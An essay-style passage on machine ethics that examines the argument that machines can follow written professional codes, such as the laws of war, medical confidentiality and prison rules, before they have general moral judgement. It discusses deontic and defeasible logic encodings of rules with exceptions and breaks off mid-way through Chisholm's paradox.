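# Programming written norms before moral judgement: hospitals, prisons and the laws of war

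## The claim that machines should learn written codes first

Machine ethics is a field of philosophy and computer science whose researchers try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Some of them claim that machines can follow the written norms of a profession or institution, including the exceptions, well before anyone knows how to give them general moral judgement. For example, a machine can work out whether a prisoner has been in solitary confinement for more than 15 days by subtracting the date the confinement began from today's date. But nobody can list in advance everything it would need to judge whether the prison is treating the prisoner decently. The staff may have followed every rule about cells, meals and exercise and still have humiliated the prisoner every day.

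The claim has no settled name, so this section calls it the "codes-first argument". It is the view that people can and should trust machines with written norms before those machines have general moral judgement. Hardly anyone doubts that a computer can count days, but people disagree about how much of the work of doctors, prison officers and soldiers is like counting days and how much is like judging decency.

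### The terms of the claim

A norm is a statement of what someone must, may or must not do. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of machine ethics programs, defines a norm in engineering terms as a constraint on an agent's behaviour that brings order to a system of many agents. A code is a written, authoritative set of norms for a role or an institution, such as a medical code, a set of prison rules or a treaty.

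Codes contain both rules, which fix the answer in advance, as a 15-day limit does, and standards, which leave the answer to whoever has to judge the case. For example, a code may allow a prison officer to use "reasonable force" without specifying how much force is reasonable in a particular situation. The difference between rules and standards is one of degree. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, counts the variety of rules among the main difficulties for any machine meant to obey the laws of war, and notes that some laws attach one specific act to one specific circumstance, while others are general about both.

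The codes-first argument has to account for standards as well as rules, because an army or a hospital cannot drop the standards from its code. A machine that could count days correctly but could not decide what is "reasonable" would be following only part of the prison's code.

General moral judgement is the ability to tell what is right in any situation, including those that no code covers. A nurse uses it when she sees that following a protocol exactly would needlessly frighten a dying patient.

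### Where the idea came from

Researchers had experimented with moral software since the early 1990s, and by 2005 machine ethics had its own symposium. A natural starting point was to program a whole moral theory from philosophy. Act utilitarianism, for example, is the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, and it looks easy to compute. For each person an act would affect, the program multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or pain by its duration and its probability. It then adds up the results and picks the act with the highest total.

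The arithmetic is trivial, but Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) observed in *Why Machine Ethics?* that the consequences of any act are essentially limitless, which may put the calculation beyond effective computation. They also found that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible acts, or none. They suggested that an engineer might instead treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a program, either specific ("Obey posted speed limits") or abstract ("Never cause harm to a human being"). The machine would then have a "bounded morality", behaving inoffensively as long as every situation it met fitted the constraints its designers had predicted.

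Allen and colleagues wrote that engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear specification. They did not propose professional codes to fill this gap, but a medical code or a treaty looks like a specification that somebody has already written. Some of the earliest working programs were similarly narrow. Nallur describes MedEthEx, a 2006 program that drew on the principles of biomedical ethics to advise on dilemmas in patient care.

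The best-known attempt was military. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and received a three-year grant of $300,000. According to Communications of the ACM, he aimed to hold armed robots to the norms that already bind human soldiers, namely the laws of war (the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict) and the rules of engagement (the orders that tell troops when and how they may use force on a given mission). *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a report for the US Navy, examined the risks of such machines. Gizmodo reported a similar idea of Lin's, a "warrior code" that would combine programmed rules with a period of learning.

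Arkin was modest about his results. The conclusion of his technical report, which the security writer Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, describes the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The press was bolder in May 2009, when Arkin's book on the subject came out. In an MSNBC story that month, which the philosopher Blackford (2009) quoted at length in his blog post *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics*, the reporter wrote that an independent war robot is in many ways easier to create than other kinds of AI, because the laws of war are more than 150 years old and numerous treaties state them clearly. MSNBC was probably not the first to publish the story, since a nearly identical notice from Georgia Tech, *Ethical Guide for Robot Warriors in the Works* (2009), is dated 18 May and credits the Discovery Channel. The remark has since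 been attributed to Arkin, but in the passage that Blackford quotes, the reporter makes it without quoting Arkin.

However, according to the same story, Arkin had designed his software for a traditional war in which civilians have left the area and anyone who points a weapon at US troops counts as a target. Blackford recognized that this was very different from distinguishing fighters from civilians in an unconventional war. One of his readers went further and called the reporter's remark naive, because knowing the laws of war is not the same as applying them. To apply them, the reader argued, a machine would have to understand the situation thoroughly and handle notions such as proportionality, which no treaty defines precisely.

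Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, made the broadest version of this claim. He argued that people doubt anyone could program morality because they feel unable to describe their own moral competence. In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, MacIntosh (2014) replied that the whole body of law in North American countries is "a good first approximation" of that competence. In the same passage, he more cautiously described three narrower kinds of code (bioethical codes, the laws of war and rules of engagement) as "rules of thumb" that will take a learner a long way. These descriptions differ because an approximation of morality can stand in for it within some margin of error, whereas a rule of thumb is useful to people who can tell when to set it aside. In a footnote to *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*,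 MacIntosh (2016) conceded that any code can meet conditions in which morality requires someone to break it, so moral expertise is more than mastery of a code.

### The five premises

None of these writers sets out the codes-first argument in full. Assembled from their work, it has five premises:

1. A person in a role, such as a nurse, a prison officer or a soldier, needs only the norms of that role to do the job acceptably.
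2. The authors of a code can write down the exceptions to its norms.
3. A machine can apply the terms of those norms without general moral judgement.
4. A machine can establish the facts on which the norms turn.
5. Once a machine is competent in one code, its designers can widen that competence from there.

The conclusion is that people can and should trust machines with the written norms of a role before those machines have general moral judgement.

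MacIntosh supports premise 1 by appealing to a division of moral labour, in which police officers, judges and legislators are each responsible for one part of the law and nobody has to master all of it.

Premise 2 is less secure, even in MacIntosh's version. A norm against treating patients without their consent has exceptions, and a medical code can list the obvious one, the unconscious patient in an emergency. MacIntosh grants that some laws spell out when people may break other laws, but he doubts that every justified breach has a law permitting it. If he is right, premise 2 holds only for the exceptions that a code's drafters foresaw, and how serious that limit is depends largely on how often unforeseen exceptions arise in a given line of work.

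Premise 3 can seem more plausible than it is when a person does the difficult part of the machine's task and this is easy to overlook. MacIntosh imagines a machine that sentences offenders more lightly the more remorse they feel. The machine follows a simple formula, but a human interviewer first scores the offender's remorse from one to ten. MacIntosh thinks such a system might be good enough to live under, and he may be right. But the interviewer, not the machine, makes whatever moral judgement the case requires.

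MacIntosh thought the facts (premise 4), not the norms, would be the main obstacle. Software can find the errors in a tax return once someone has entered the figures, he wrote, but is very poor at recognising a signature on a cheque. It can suggest a diagnosis from a typed list of symptoms, but has difficulty detecting that a patient is in pain. He concluded that a machine general, which works from reports, would be easier to build than a machine soldier, which has to recognise things for itself. These examples are dated, since software reads images far better now than it did in 2016. But machines still depend on being given the right facts. A machine that counts days in solitary confinement will get the count wrong if the prison has misrecorded when the confinement began.

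Premise 5 rests more on proposals than on results. In *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints*, Powers (2011) proposed an "incrementalist" account, in which designers adapt a machine's constraints each time it gains a new ability that matters morally. He argued that this allows progress while knowledge of both ethics and engineering is still limited. Nallur speculates that a separate ethics for each domain might be a stepping stone towards machines that behave ethically in general.

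If premises 1 to 4 are true of a role, a machine can follow that role's code, even if it never learns to do anything else. Premise 5 would make the code a first step towards something broader. The five premises are not enough to justify the "should" in the conclusion, which also requires a comparison with the people who do the job today. MacIntosh argues that machines may take over these functions if they perform them at least as well as fallible humans do. He expects them to meet this standard because people are partial, tire easily and give in to temptation.

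### Three senses of "easier"

The reporter who called war robots "easier" in 2009 could have meant any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One norm may be easier than another in the sense that it is easier to write down. The age and clarity of the treaties are relevant only to this sense of "easier". Negotiators have already written down the laws of war, but nobody has managed to write down what decency requires.

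A norm may also be easier to apply, meaning that a machine can get from the words and the facts to the right verdict with little trouble. Norms that are easy in one sense are often hard in the other. "Reasonable force" is easy to write down, but applying it may take years of experience. A tax code is long and laborious to write out for a machine, but most of it is mechanical to apply once the machine has the figures. MacIntosh points out that even someone who sees law as open-ended argument over ambiguous rules can accept that a machine might handle income tax or parking fines.

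Finally, it may be easier to check whether a machine has applied a norm correctly. Machine ethics has been weak at this kind of checking. Nallur found no generally accepted test cases in the field. Builders of ethical software mostly try it on stock dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose whether a runaway tram kills five workers or one. Of the ten systems he compares in detail, three had undergone user studies, and four had undergone neither user studies nor simulations. A written code should help, because an auditor can compare the machine's verdict with the text, but it helps most where a rule fixes the answer. An auditor checking whether a machine was right to call an officer's force reasonable needs the same judgement that the machine was supposed to manage without.

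The 15-day limit is easy in all three senses, so it illustrates the codes-first argument well without testing it much.

### Defenders and critics

Arkin and MacIntosh are the most prominent defenders of this claim. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Arkin opposes a ban on autonomous weapons but would accept a moratorium until machines have had a chance to show whether they can master the rules of war. MacIntosh goes much further and argues that respect for the rule of law requires people to automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as far as they can.

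Schieman, a critic who teaches at the US Military Academy, accepts that a lethal machine would have to follow the laws of war but argues that this is far harder than it looks. Another critic, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, believes that robots should never have authority over life and death. In an interview quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he said that a robot might have some rules of ethics installed "but it won't really care". His objection would stand even if all five premises were true, because it concerns what kind of agent may take a life, however well that agent follows the rules.

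## Why a professional role may need less than the whole of morality

Prison officers search cells but leave sentencing to judges. The first premise of the codes-first argument generalises from arrangements like this one to claim that people need only the norms of their role to do the job acceptably. If that is true of people, a machine that takes over the role should need no more.

### The division of moral labour

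MacIntosh's argument for this premise begins with the division of moral labour. Ordinary citizens, for example, make the decisions that affect only their own welfare, while commanders-in-chief decide when and how to wage war. Nobody has to master all of morality, so only the system as a whole has to act as a perfectly wise person would.

He puts the last step in terms of the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. An agent would pass a moral version if its conduct were indistinguishable from that of someone wise and good in every circumstance. No police officer could pass such a test, and nobody asks them to. People hope the justice system will convict only the guilty, but they do not expect an expert in gathering evidence to know how to select a jury.

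MacIntosh adds that many roles are already close to mechanical. Police officers can complain that a law is working badly, but they cannot change it. Officials who use a checklist to decide whether to admit refugees are, in his words, "very slow cogs" in a procedure that policymakers designed. Armed forces divide the work even within a single attack. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) splits an attack into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and notes that with many modern weapons, people directly control only the decision about whom to target.

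This argument has a gap, because people who work in a divided system can do more than their own part. A clerk who notices that a warrant names the wrong man can speak up, even if checking names is somebody else's job. This spare capacity may be why the system as a whole works tolerably well. If a hospital replaces one pharmacist's check with a program, the doctors and nurses can still catch a strange result, but if it replaces every check, nobody is left to notice a mistake that no role is assigned to catch. MacIntosh covers this case by requiring the machines to do about as well as the people they replace, together as well as individually. But whether they would is an empirical question that the division of labour does not settle.

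Some roles depend on who holds them as well as on how competently the holder performs. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, defends autonomous weapons against the charge that using them would make even a defensive war disproportionate. Yet he doubts that a machine could properly start hostilities, because just war theory reserves that decision for states and other political bodies. A machine could therefore make the same decision as a good government and still lack the authority to make it.

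### Impartiality and the rule of law

The division of labour suggests that a machine could need less than the whole of morality. MacIntosh argues from the rule of law that a machine could do its part better than a person. The point of the rule of law, he writes, is that people should live by principles applied impartially and to the benefit of all. But the people who administer the law are partial, tire easily, and cannot work out everything their principles imply. Engineers could build machines without these failings, so he concludes that a society that takes the rule of law seriously should automate its administration.

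MacIntosh's answer to the objection that engineers have the same failings is that they work under better conditions. A programmer has time to think, colleagues and legislators can check the work, and interest groups can examine it for bias, whereas a police officer may have to decide in seconds. He gives the example of a foreign power that is tempted to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would also use the weapons to oppress the other side in revenge for past religious conflicts. He suggests that autonomous weapons the foreign power had programmed itself might act with more restraint.

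The rule-of-law argument is a good one for automating tasks that mainly require impartial application, but a poor one where the rule itself is bad. A machine that applies a biased rule with perfect consistency harms everyone the rule covers, which is more people than a single biased official would deal with. Human officials also sometimes soften a bad rule by applying it loosely, which is a defect under the rule-of-law argument.

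In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin makes a narrower claim, which concerns only war. He suggests that robots may be able to follow the laws of war as well as human soldiers do without replicating the full moral faculties of humans. He treats this as something engineers have yet to establish. He also acknowledges problems that would remain even if robots complied fully, such as the risk that governments will go to war more readily and the effect of robots on squad cohesion.

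### Orders that soldiers and doctors should refuse

One objection to the premise is that professional codes depend on standards outside themselves. The Rome Statute, the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court, is a clear example. Under Article 33, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders escapes criminal responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Article 33 does not spell out a duty to refuse, but a soldier who obeys a manifestly unlawful order can go to prison for it, so the effect is much the same in practice.

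Doctors face a broader demand. In its Code of Medical Ethics, the American Medical Association says that a physician's ethical responsibilities usually exceed her legal duties and should override them in exceptional cases of unjust laws. A doctor who knew nothing about right and wrong beyond the rest of the code would not know when this provision applied.

Defenders of the codes-first argument have a reasonable answer in the case of soldiers. The limit on obedience is itself a written norm, so engineers can program a machine to check each order against the laws of war before acting on it. The machine has no career or comrades to worry about, so it might refuse more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old. The word "manifestly" also makes the task easier, because the machine would only have to catch blatant cases. But the wording of a criminal order rarely shows that it is criminal. An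 officer may order a unit to "clear" a village, and somebody has to work out what that will mean for the people in it. That is a problem of applying terms and establishing facts, however, so it belongs to premises 3 and 4.

The answer works much less well for doctors. The American Medical Association gives no list of unjust laws, and it could not write a complete one. A program could store the provision but could not make the judgement it refers to. MacIntosh accepts the general point that a machine that obeyed the law blindly would show that it did not fully understand what law is. He says this would be a failure of the whole enterprise of automating legal institutions, and concludes that a machine would also have to take part in morality to take a full part in law.

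People also refuse orders that involve no unjust law or crime. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a nurse whose chief physician has explicitly ordered medication for an unwilling patient. The nurse knows that the patient can do without the drug and refuses out of concern for the patient's autonomy. Staff in an ordinary hospital could easily face such a choice, and an experienced nurse who never questioned an order like this would be worse at the job.

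A more promising reply is to let a person supply the moral judgement that the machine lacks. According to *A case for “killer robots”*, Burri argued in 2018 that lethal robots need not be sophisticated moral deliberators, as long as a conscientious commander deploys them only where they can identify conditions sufficient to make lethal harm permissible. A hospital could likewise let a machine dispense only drugs that the patient has already agreed to take. This would be a sensible way to use such machines, but it supports only the weaker premise that the norms of a role are enough for the machine's share of the job. The machine and the commander fill the role together, and the commander still needs general moral judgement.

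### The prison doctor's two duties

Even a complete code may not help someone who holds two roles at once. A prison doctor owes care to her patients, but she also works for, or at least alongside, the people who punish them. Writers on medical ethics call this "dual loyalty". The conflict becomes acute when a prison director asks her to certify that a prisoner is fit for punishment, such as isolation. If she signs, she uses her medical knowledge to help the prison harm her patient. If she refuses, the director may punish the prisoner anyway, without anyone having checked his health. A machine programmed with both codes could derive an instruction to certify him from the prison's code and an instruction not to from the medical code.

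The best reply is that drafters can settle such conflicts in writing, as they did here. Under the United Nations' 1955 rules for the treatment of prisoners, prisons could not impose close confinement or a reduced diet unless a medical officer certified in writing that the prisoner could sustain it. In 1982 the General Assembly adopted principles of medical ethics that condemned certifying prisoners as fit for punishments that might damage their health and that international instruments did not allow. The 2015 revision of the prison rules, known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, went further and barred health staff from any role in imposing disciplinary sanctions. Health staff must still visit isolated prisoners every day and report any harm to the director. A machine working from the 2015 text would have clear instructions on how to answer the director's request and what to do afterwards.

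But the United Nations took 60 years to get from the first text to the last. A machine that followed the 1955 rules in 1975 would have issued the certificates as required. The people who recognised that doctors should not issue them could not have learned this from the rule that required it. So written priorities can replace judgement about a known conflict between duties, but only after someone has used judgement to recognise the conflict and decide which duty should give way.

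One advantage of machines is that a prison can run separate programs for care and discipline, whereas it may have only one doctor, who cannot avoid holding both roles. But separate programs would not be enough if they shared data. If a medical program gave each prisoner a health score and the disciplinary program checked it before assigning a punishment cell, the score would work as a certificate of fitness for punishment, although nobody had asked a doctor to sign one.

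### Acting for the right reasons

The objections so far concern what a machine would do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise a different one, alongside their better-known argument that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. They claim that acting well in matters of life and death means acting for the right reasons, which no machine can do. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects this argument as unsound but notes that it is meant to hold even if machines come to make moral decisions as good as those of humans. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) explains that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted an objection that did not depend on the current state of the technology and that might count against weapons without also counting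 against driverless cars.

Purves and colleagues rely on examples of human soldiers. In one, a racist enlists in a just war because it gives him a chance to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the laws of war, and everyone he kills is a legitimate target. Most people would still think there was something wrong with sending him. Purves and colleagues think the same of sending a sociopath who follows every order but to whom moral considerations mean nothing. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, since it can register that a man is about to shoot a child but cannot treat this as a reason to stop him. They consider this a strong reason against using such weapons, but one that other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

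Real soldiers, however, do not all have ideal motives. Young argues in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On his view, reasons for acting favour human soldiers only if those soldiers are ideal. This seems right about the racist, whose motive is bad. It is less convincing about the sociopath, whose problem is that he has no moral motive, because the machine has none either.

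It is also unclear how much the reasons for an act matter to the person on the receiving end. MacIntosh asks his readers to imagine that they are about to be captured and must choose between a quick death by machine and a slow beheading by a human enemy. He expects most of them to choose the machine. A human killer who could take pity and does not may add anguish to the victim's death, whereas death by machine is more like dying in a natural disaster. He also argues that someone dying of thirst in a desert would drink water dropped by a drone, and would not feel insulted that no human had chosen to help. But he admits that a person might prefer a gentle death at the hands of a loving spouse to death by an impersonal euthanasia machine.

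These examples show that people can reasonably prefer a machine, but being killed by one may still involve a wrong. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a human or a machine does the killing. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other humans, who can understand the value of a life, so a commander who sends a machine disrespects the soldiers it targets. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have typically acknowledged, but he still thinks something about it is ethically problematic.

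An understanding between enemy soldiers has no obvious counterpart in a hospital or a prison, so the objection has to be assessed role by role. A prisoner whose release date comes from a program wants the date to be right and has little reason to care about the program's motives. For a dying patient, a carer's motives may be a large part of the care. MacIntosh agrees that nursing, especially palliative care, should be done with compassion. He would let an unfeeling machine do the physical work if the hospital were short of staff, but he calls this morally second best.

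The reasons for following a rule also matter in practice. A nurse who follows a protocol because she wants to spare her patients pain will notice when it starts to cause pain, while a machine without that aim will keep following it. Engineers might be able to correct part of this problem. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so their designers should want them to recognise human blame and respond to it appropriately. Such a robot would still depend on someone else to notice the mistake first.

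### Norms that machines can apply but not make

Drawing on Kant, MacIntosh argues that a machine with no goals of its own is not entitled to help write moral rules. On his account, morality consists largely of rules about when people must help, or at least not obstruct, one another in pursuing goals that matter to them. Everyone is entitled to help write these rules because everyone has a stake in them, which a machine without goals lacks. In the 2014 version of his paper, MacIntosh concludes that such machines could only compile human norms, check them for consistency, administer them and enforce them. In 2016 he added that an unfeeling machine might turn out to be fit to rule people, because it could work out which rules would let everyone thrive, and yet not be fit to vote alongside them.

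MacIntosh also writes that a machine should be free to choose its own behaviour only when it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the contexts where people expect it to work. This sounds very close to his opponents' position, but he differs from them in thinking that each level of an institution carries out the decisions of the level above, so a machine that applies a code is implementing choices that people have already made. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) similarly denies that autonomous weapons are full ethical agents, because their coding restricts them.

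This limit matters for premise 1 because professionals do more than apply their codes. Physicians wrote the American Medical Association's code and keep revising it, partly in response to what they see on the wards. A machine could report how often a rule leads to complaints, but only people with something at stake can say whether the complaints are a good reason to change it. A hospital that automated most of its nursing could therefore follow today's code very well but have fewer people able to say what is wrong with it.

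### Aligning AI with a role

The idea that a machine should follow the norms of its role has since spread well beyond weapons. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend or as they ought to act, have often treated human preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose instead that a system should meet the normative criteria appropriate to the task or role in which it serves someone. For a narrow system, its designers would have to work out these criteria task by task. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant, not the preferences of one user or the whole of human morality. People's preferences would still be useful as evidence of what the standards are. For example, a person who rates one answer as less harmful than another helps a machine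 learn what harmlessness requires.

This resembles MacIntosh's division of moral labour but differs in two ways. He mostly has in mind existing offices with written rules and superiors who can correct mistakes, whereas somebody still has to interpret the ideal of a good assistant. Unlike his judges and police officers, a general-purpose assistant also doesn't work within fixed limits. One user may ask it to check a drug dose, and the next to draft a letter refusing a prisoner parole.

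AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* takes the opposite view about systems this broad, arguing that machines that are both generally intelligent and good must make their own moral judgements. The two positions conflict less over narrow roles. A program that calculates release dates can leave most of morality to other people because most moral questions will never arise in its work. An assistant that takes requests from nurses, prison officers and soldiers will face many of those questions, and it can't work out which requests to refuse just from knowing that its role is to assist.

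## Writing rules with their exceptions for a machine

Premise 2 of the codes-first argument is that the people who write a code can write down the exceptions to its norms. An English version is not enough for a machine, which needs the exceptions in a form from which it can calculate what to do, and ordinary logic handles exceptions badly.

### Why "if A then B" is not enough

In classical logic, once A is true, "if A then B" yields B whatever else is true. Suppose a programmer gives a hospital's machine two rules: if something is information about a patient, telling anyone is forbidden, and if the patient consents, telling is permitted. As soon as a patient consents, the machine derives that telling is both forbidden and permitted, which is a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including a duty to publish the patient's records.

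The programmer could build the exceptions into the rule instead, so that telling is forbidden if the patient has not consented, nobody is in danger and the patient has no reportable disease. This version is consistent, but the machine has to rule out every exception before concluding that it must keep a secret. A hospital can rarely prove that nobody is in danger, so the machine would hardly ever derive a duty of confidentiality. The hospital would also have to rewrite the rule whenever somebody thought of a new exception.

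People usually assume that a general rule applies until they learn something that defeats it. Logicians call such a rule "defeasible" and the reasoning "non-monotonic", which means that new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) chose a non-monotonic language for an ethical customer-service chatbot because ethical rules have exceptions.

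### Obligations, permissions and priorities

A machine also has to distinguish what ought to happen from what does happen. If it stored the rule as a statement of fact, "nobody tells anyone about a patient", a leak would make its records contradictory instead of recording a breach. Deontic logic solves this with three operators. O *p* means that *p* is obligatory, F *p* that it is forbidden and P *p* that it is permitted. F and P can both be defined using O, since F *p* means there is an obligation not to do *p*, and P *p* means there is no such obligation.

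In the standard version of this logic, something is obligatory if it holds in every ideal world, that is, every world where people comply with all the norms. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, explain that it also assumes at least one ideal world exists. It follows that nobody can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

Defeasible deontic logic combines the three operators with defeasible rules. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes each rule as having a name, some conditions and a conclusion, with a separate list of priorities that records which rule prevails when two conflict. To prove a conclusion, a program first finds a rule for it whose conditions are met. It must then show, for every rule with the opposite conclusion, either that the rule does not apply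 or that a stronger rule defeats it.

### A confidentiality code in four rules

Take a simplified medical code. Staff must not disclose information about a patient unless the patient consents, or unless an identifiable person faces serious and imminent danger, in which case they must warn that person only. They must also report listed diseases to the health authority. If *y* stands for any person or body other than the patient, a programmer can write the code like this:

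```
secrecy:  information about a patient             =>  F tell(y)
consent:  the patient agrees that y may know      =>  P tell(y)
danger:   y is identifiable and in serious
          and imminent danger                     =>  O tell(y)
disease:  the patient has a listed disease
          and y is the health authority           =>  O tell(y)

consent > secrecy     danger > secrecy     disease > secrecy
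```

The last line gives the priorities, so each exception prevails over the general ban.

Suppose a patient's employer phones the hospital to ask for her diagnosis, and she has not agreed to share it. Only the secrecy rule applies, so the hospital must not tell him. If she later signs a form naming her employer, the consent rule also applies and overrides the secrecy rule. The hospital may then tell her employer, but it does not have to. It still must not tell her sister, because the form does not name her.

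In another case, a man tells his psychiatrist that he is going to kill his former partner tonight. The danger rule applies to her, so the hospital must warn her. The word "only" needs no separate rule, because the general ban still covers everybody else. Everybody else includes the police, so a machine that followed this code to the letter would not call them, though a psychiatrist might well do so.

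Or suppose a patient with tuberculosis, which is on the list, asks the hospital to tell nobody. The disease rule applies, so the hospital must report him to the health authority whether or not he consents.

In the last case, a bus driver has begun to have blackouts and refuses to stop driving. He does not consent to disclosure, and his condition is not on the list. His future passengers are in danger, but nobody can identify them yet. No exception applies, so the machine outputs that the hospital must not tell the bus company or the licensing authority. Many people would think this wrong. The machine derives this answer in the same way as it does for the curious employer, and nothing in its output marks the case as one that the drafters may have overlooked.

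### The British Nationality Act as a program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) is the best-known attempt to write a real statute as rules a machine can apply. It translates a large part of the 1981 act into Prolog, a programming language built on rules of the form "A if B and C". Under section 1, for example, a child born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled there when the child was born. To determine whether someone is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion to its conditions and prompts the user for any missing facts. It can also explain how it reached its answer.

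Sergot and colleagues handled most exceptions by adding a "not" condition to the general rule. Section 11 makes certain people citizens "subject to" a subsection that excludes some of them. The program therefore classes a person as a citizen if they meet the main conditions and the subsection does not exclude them. It treats a "not" condition as met when it fails to show the opposite. This method relies on the closed-world assumption that anything the program cannot show to be true is false.

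The closed-world assumption fails for abandoned babies. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that relied entirely on the assumption could not show that either parent qualifies, so it would conclude that neither does and refuse citizenship to the children the provision protects. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask about the parents' status only after someone had identified both of them. They also noticed that if the parents turned up later and did not qualify, the program would have to withdraw the child's citizenship. The drafters do not seem to have anticipated this, since the act makes no provision for it.

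In the confidentiality code, the same assumption is cautious when the machine treats consent as absent because none is recorded, but someone could die if it treats danger as absent for the same reason.

The project is good evidence that programmers can encode exceptions that a statute already contains. But Sergot and colleagues chose an act that was relatively self-contained and had no case law at the time. They tested the program on only a limited number of cases. They also left vague conditions to the user, so its answer might be that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character".

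### Proving what a code guarantees

A formal code also lets programmers check some of its consequences before anyone uses it. In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello described two imaginary hospital robots, one that could end a patient's life support and another that could delay pain medication. Furbach and colleagues rewrote the example in standard deontic logic and gave it to Hyper, a program that searches for proofs.

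The example has four candidate codes. J obliges the first robot to end life support, and J* adds a duty for the second robot to delay the medication. O forbids the second robot to delay the medication, and O* adds a ban on ending life support. The programmers also ranked the outcomes from best, where neither robot acts, to worst, where both do.

Furbach and colleagues used Hyper to check whether the norms could still permit something other than the best outcome when O* was in force. Hyper showed in 2.596 seconds that they could not. Only O* passes this test. O fails because it leaves the first robot free to end life support.

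This is an advantage of written codes, since nobody can construct such a proof about a nurse's conscience. But the proof shows only that the best outcome follows if the robots comply, not that they will comply or that the outcomes were ranked correctly. A patient who had refused further life support might rank them differently, and the example has no exception for such a patient.

### Care robots and "unless"

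Researchers who work on care robots have developed a way of writing rules with exceptions that doctors, lawyers and ethicists can read. These are called SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, discuss an example from a nursing home. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them unless she is undressed. In that case it should refuse and explain why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

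Troquard and colleagues argue that "A unless B" does not mean "A if and only if not B", because "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not rule out her joining from Rome by video. On their reading, "unless" settles only what happens when the exception is absent, and the words "in which case" have to settle what happens when it is present. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that even this reading leads to inconsistencies when exceptions are chained, and restates the pattern. Troquard and colleagues turn the curtain rule into three plain conditionals, one each for a resident who is dressed, undressed and calm, or undressed and distressed. The order of the exceptions matters, since distress counts only once the robot has established that she is undressed.

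Such rules can conflict in ways that are hard to spot by eye. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict that automatic checking found in the rules for a prototype home-care robot. One rule required the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another required it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, but banned it from calling for several minutes if the user did not agree. If a user fell, refused help and then the smoke alarm went off, the robot would be both required and forbidden to call. Cutting the ban to one minute resolved the conflict, because the robot then had time to call before the two minutes were up.

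A different tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, found a worse problem in the same rule. Someone lying unconscious on the floor cannot agree to a call for help, so the robot would never have made one. The revised rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not agree, so the robot now also needs to be able to detect whether the user is responsive.

LEGOS-SLEEC could find this mistake because the developers had specified the robot's purpose. The tool checks the rules against a list of functions that must remain possible and harms that the rules must prevent. It will not detect a missing exception unless the omission blocks a listed function or allows a listed harm. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents the tool, reports an evaluation with four people from different disciplines, so there is not yet much evidence about how well such groups compile these lists.

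### Duties that arise from a breach

Some duties exist only because someone has broken another one. A hospital that leaks a patient's records should tell her, although it should not have leaked them in the first place. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that duties of this kind cause trouble for standard deontic logic. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, but a medical version works equally well:

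1. The hospital ought not to leak the records.
2. It ought to be that, if the hospital does not leak them, it does not send the patient a notice of a leak.
3. If the hospital leaks them, it ought to send the notice.
4. The hospital leaks them.

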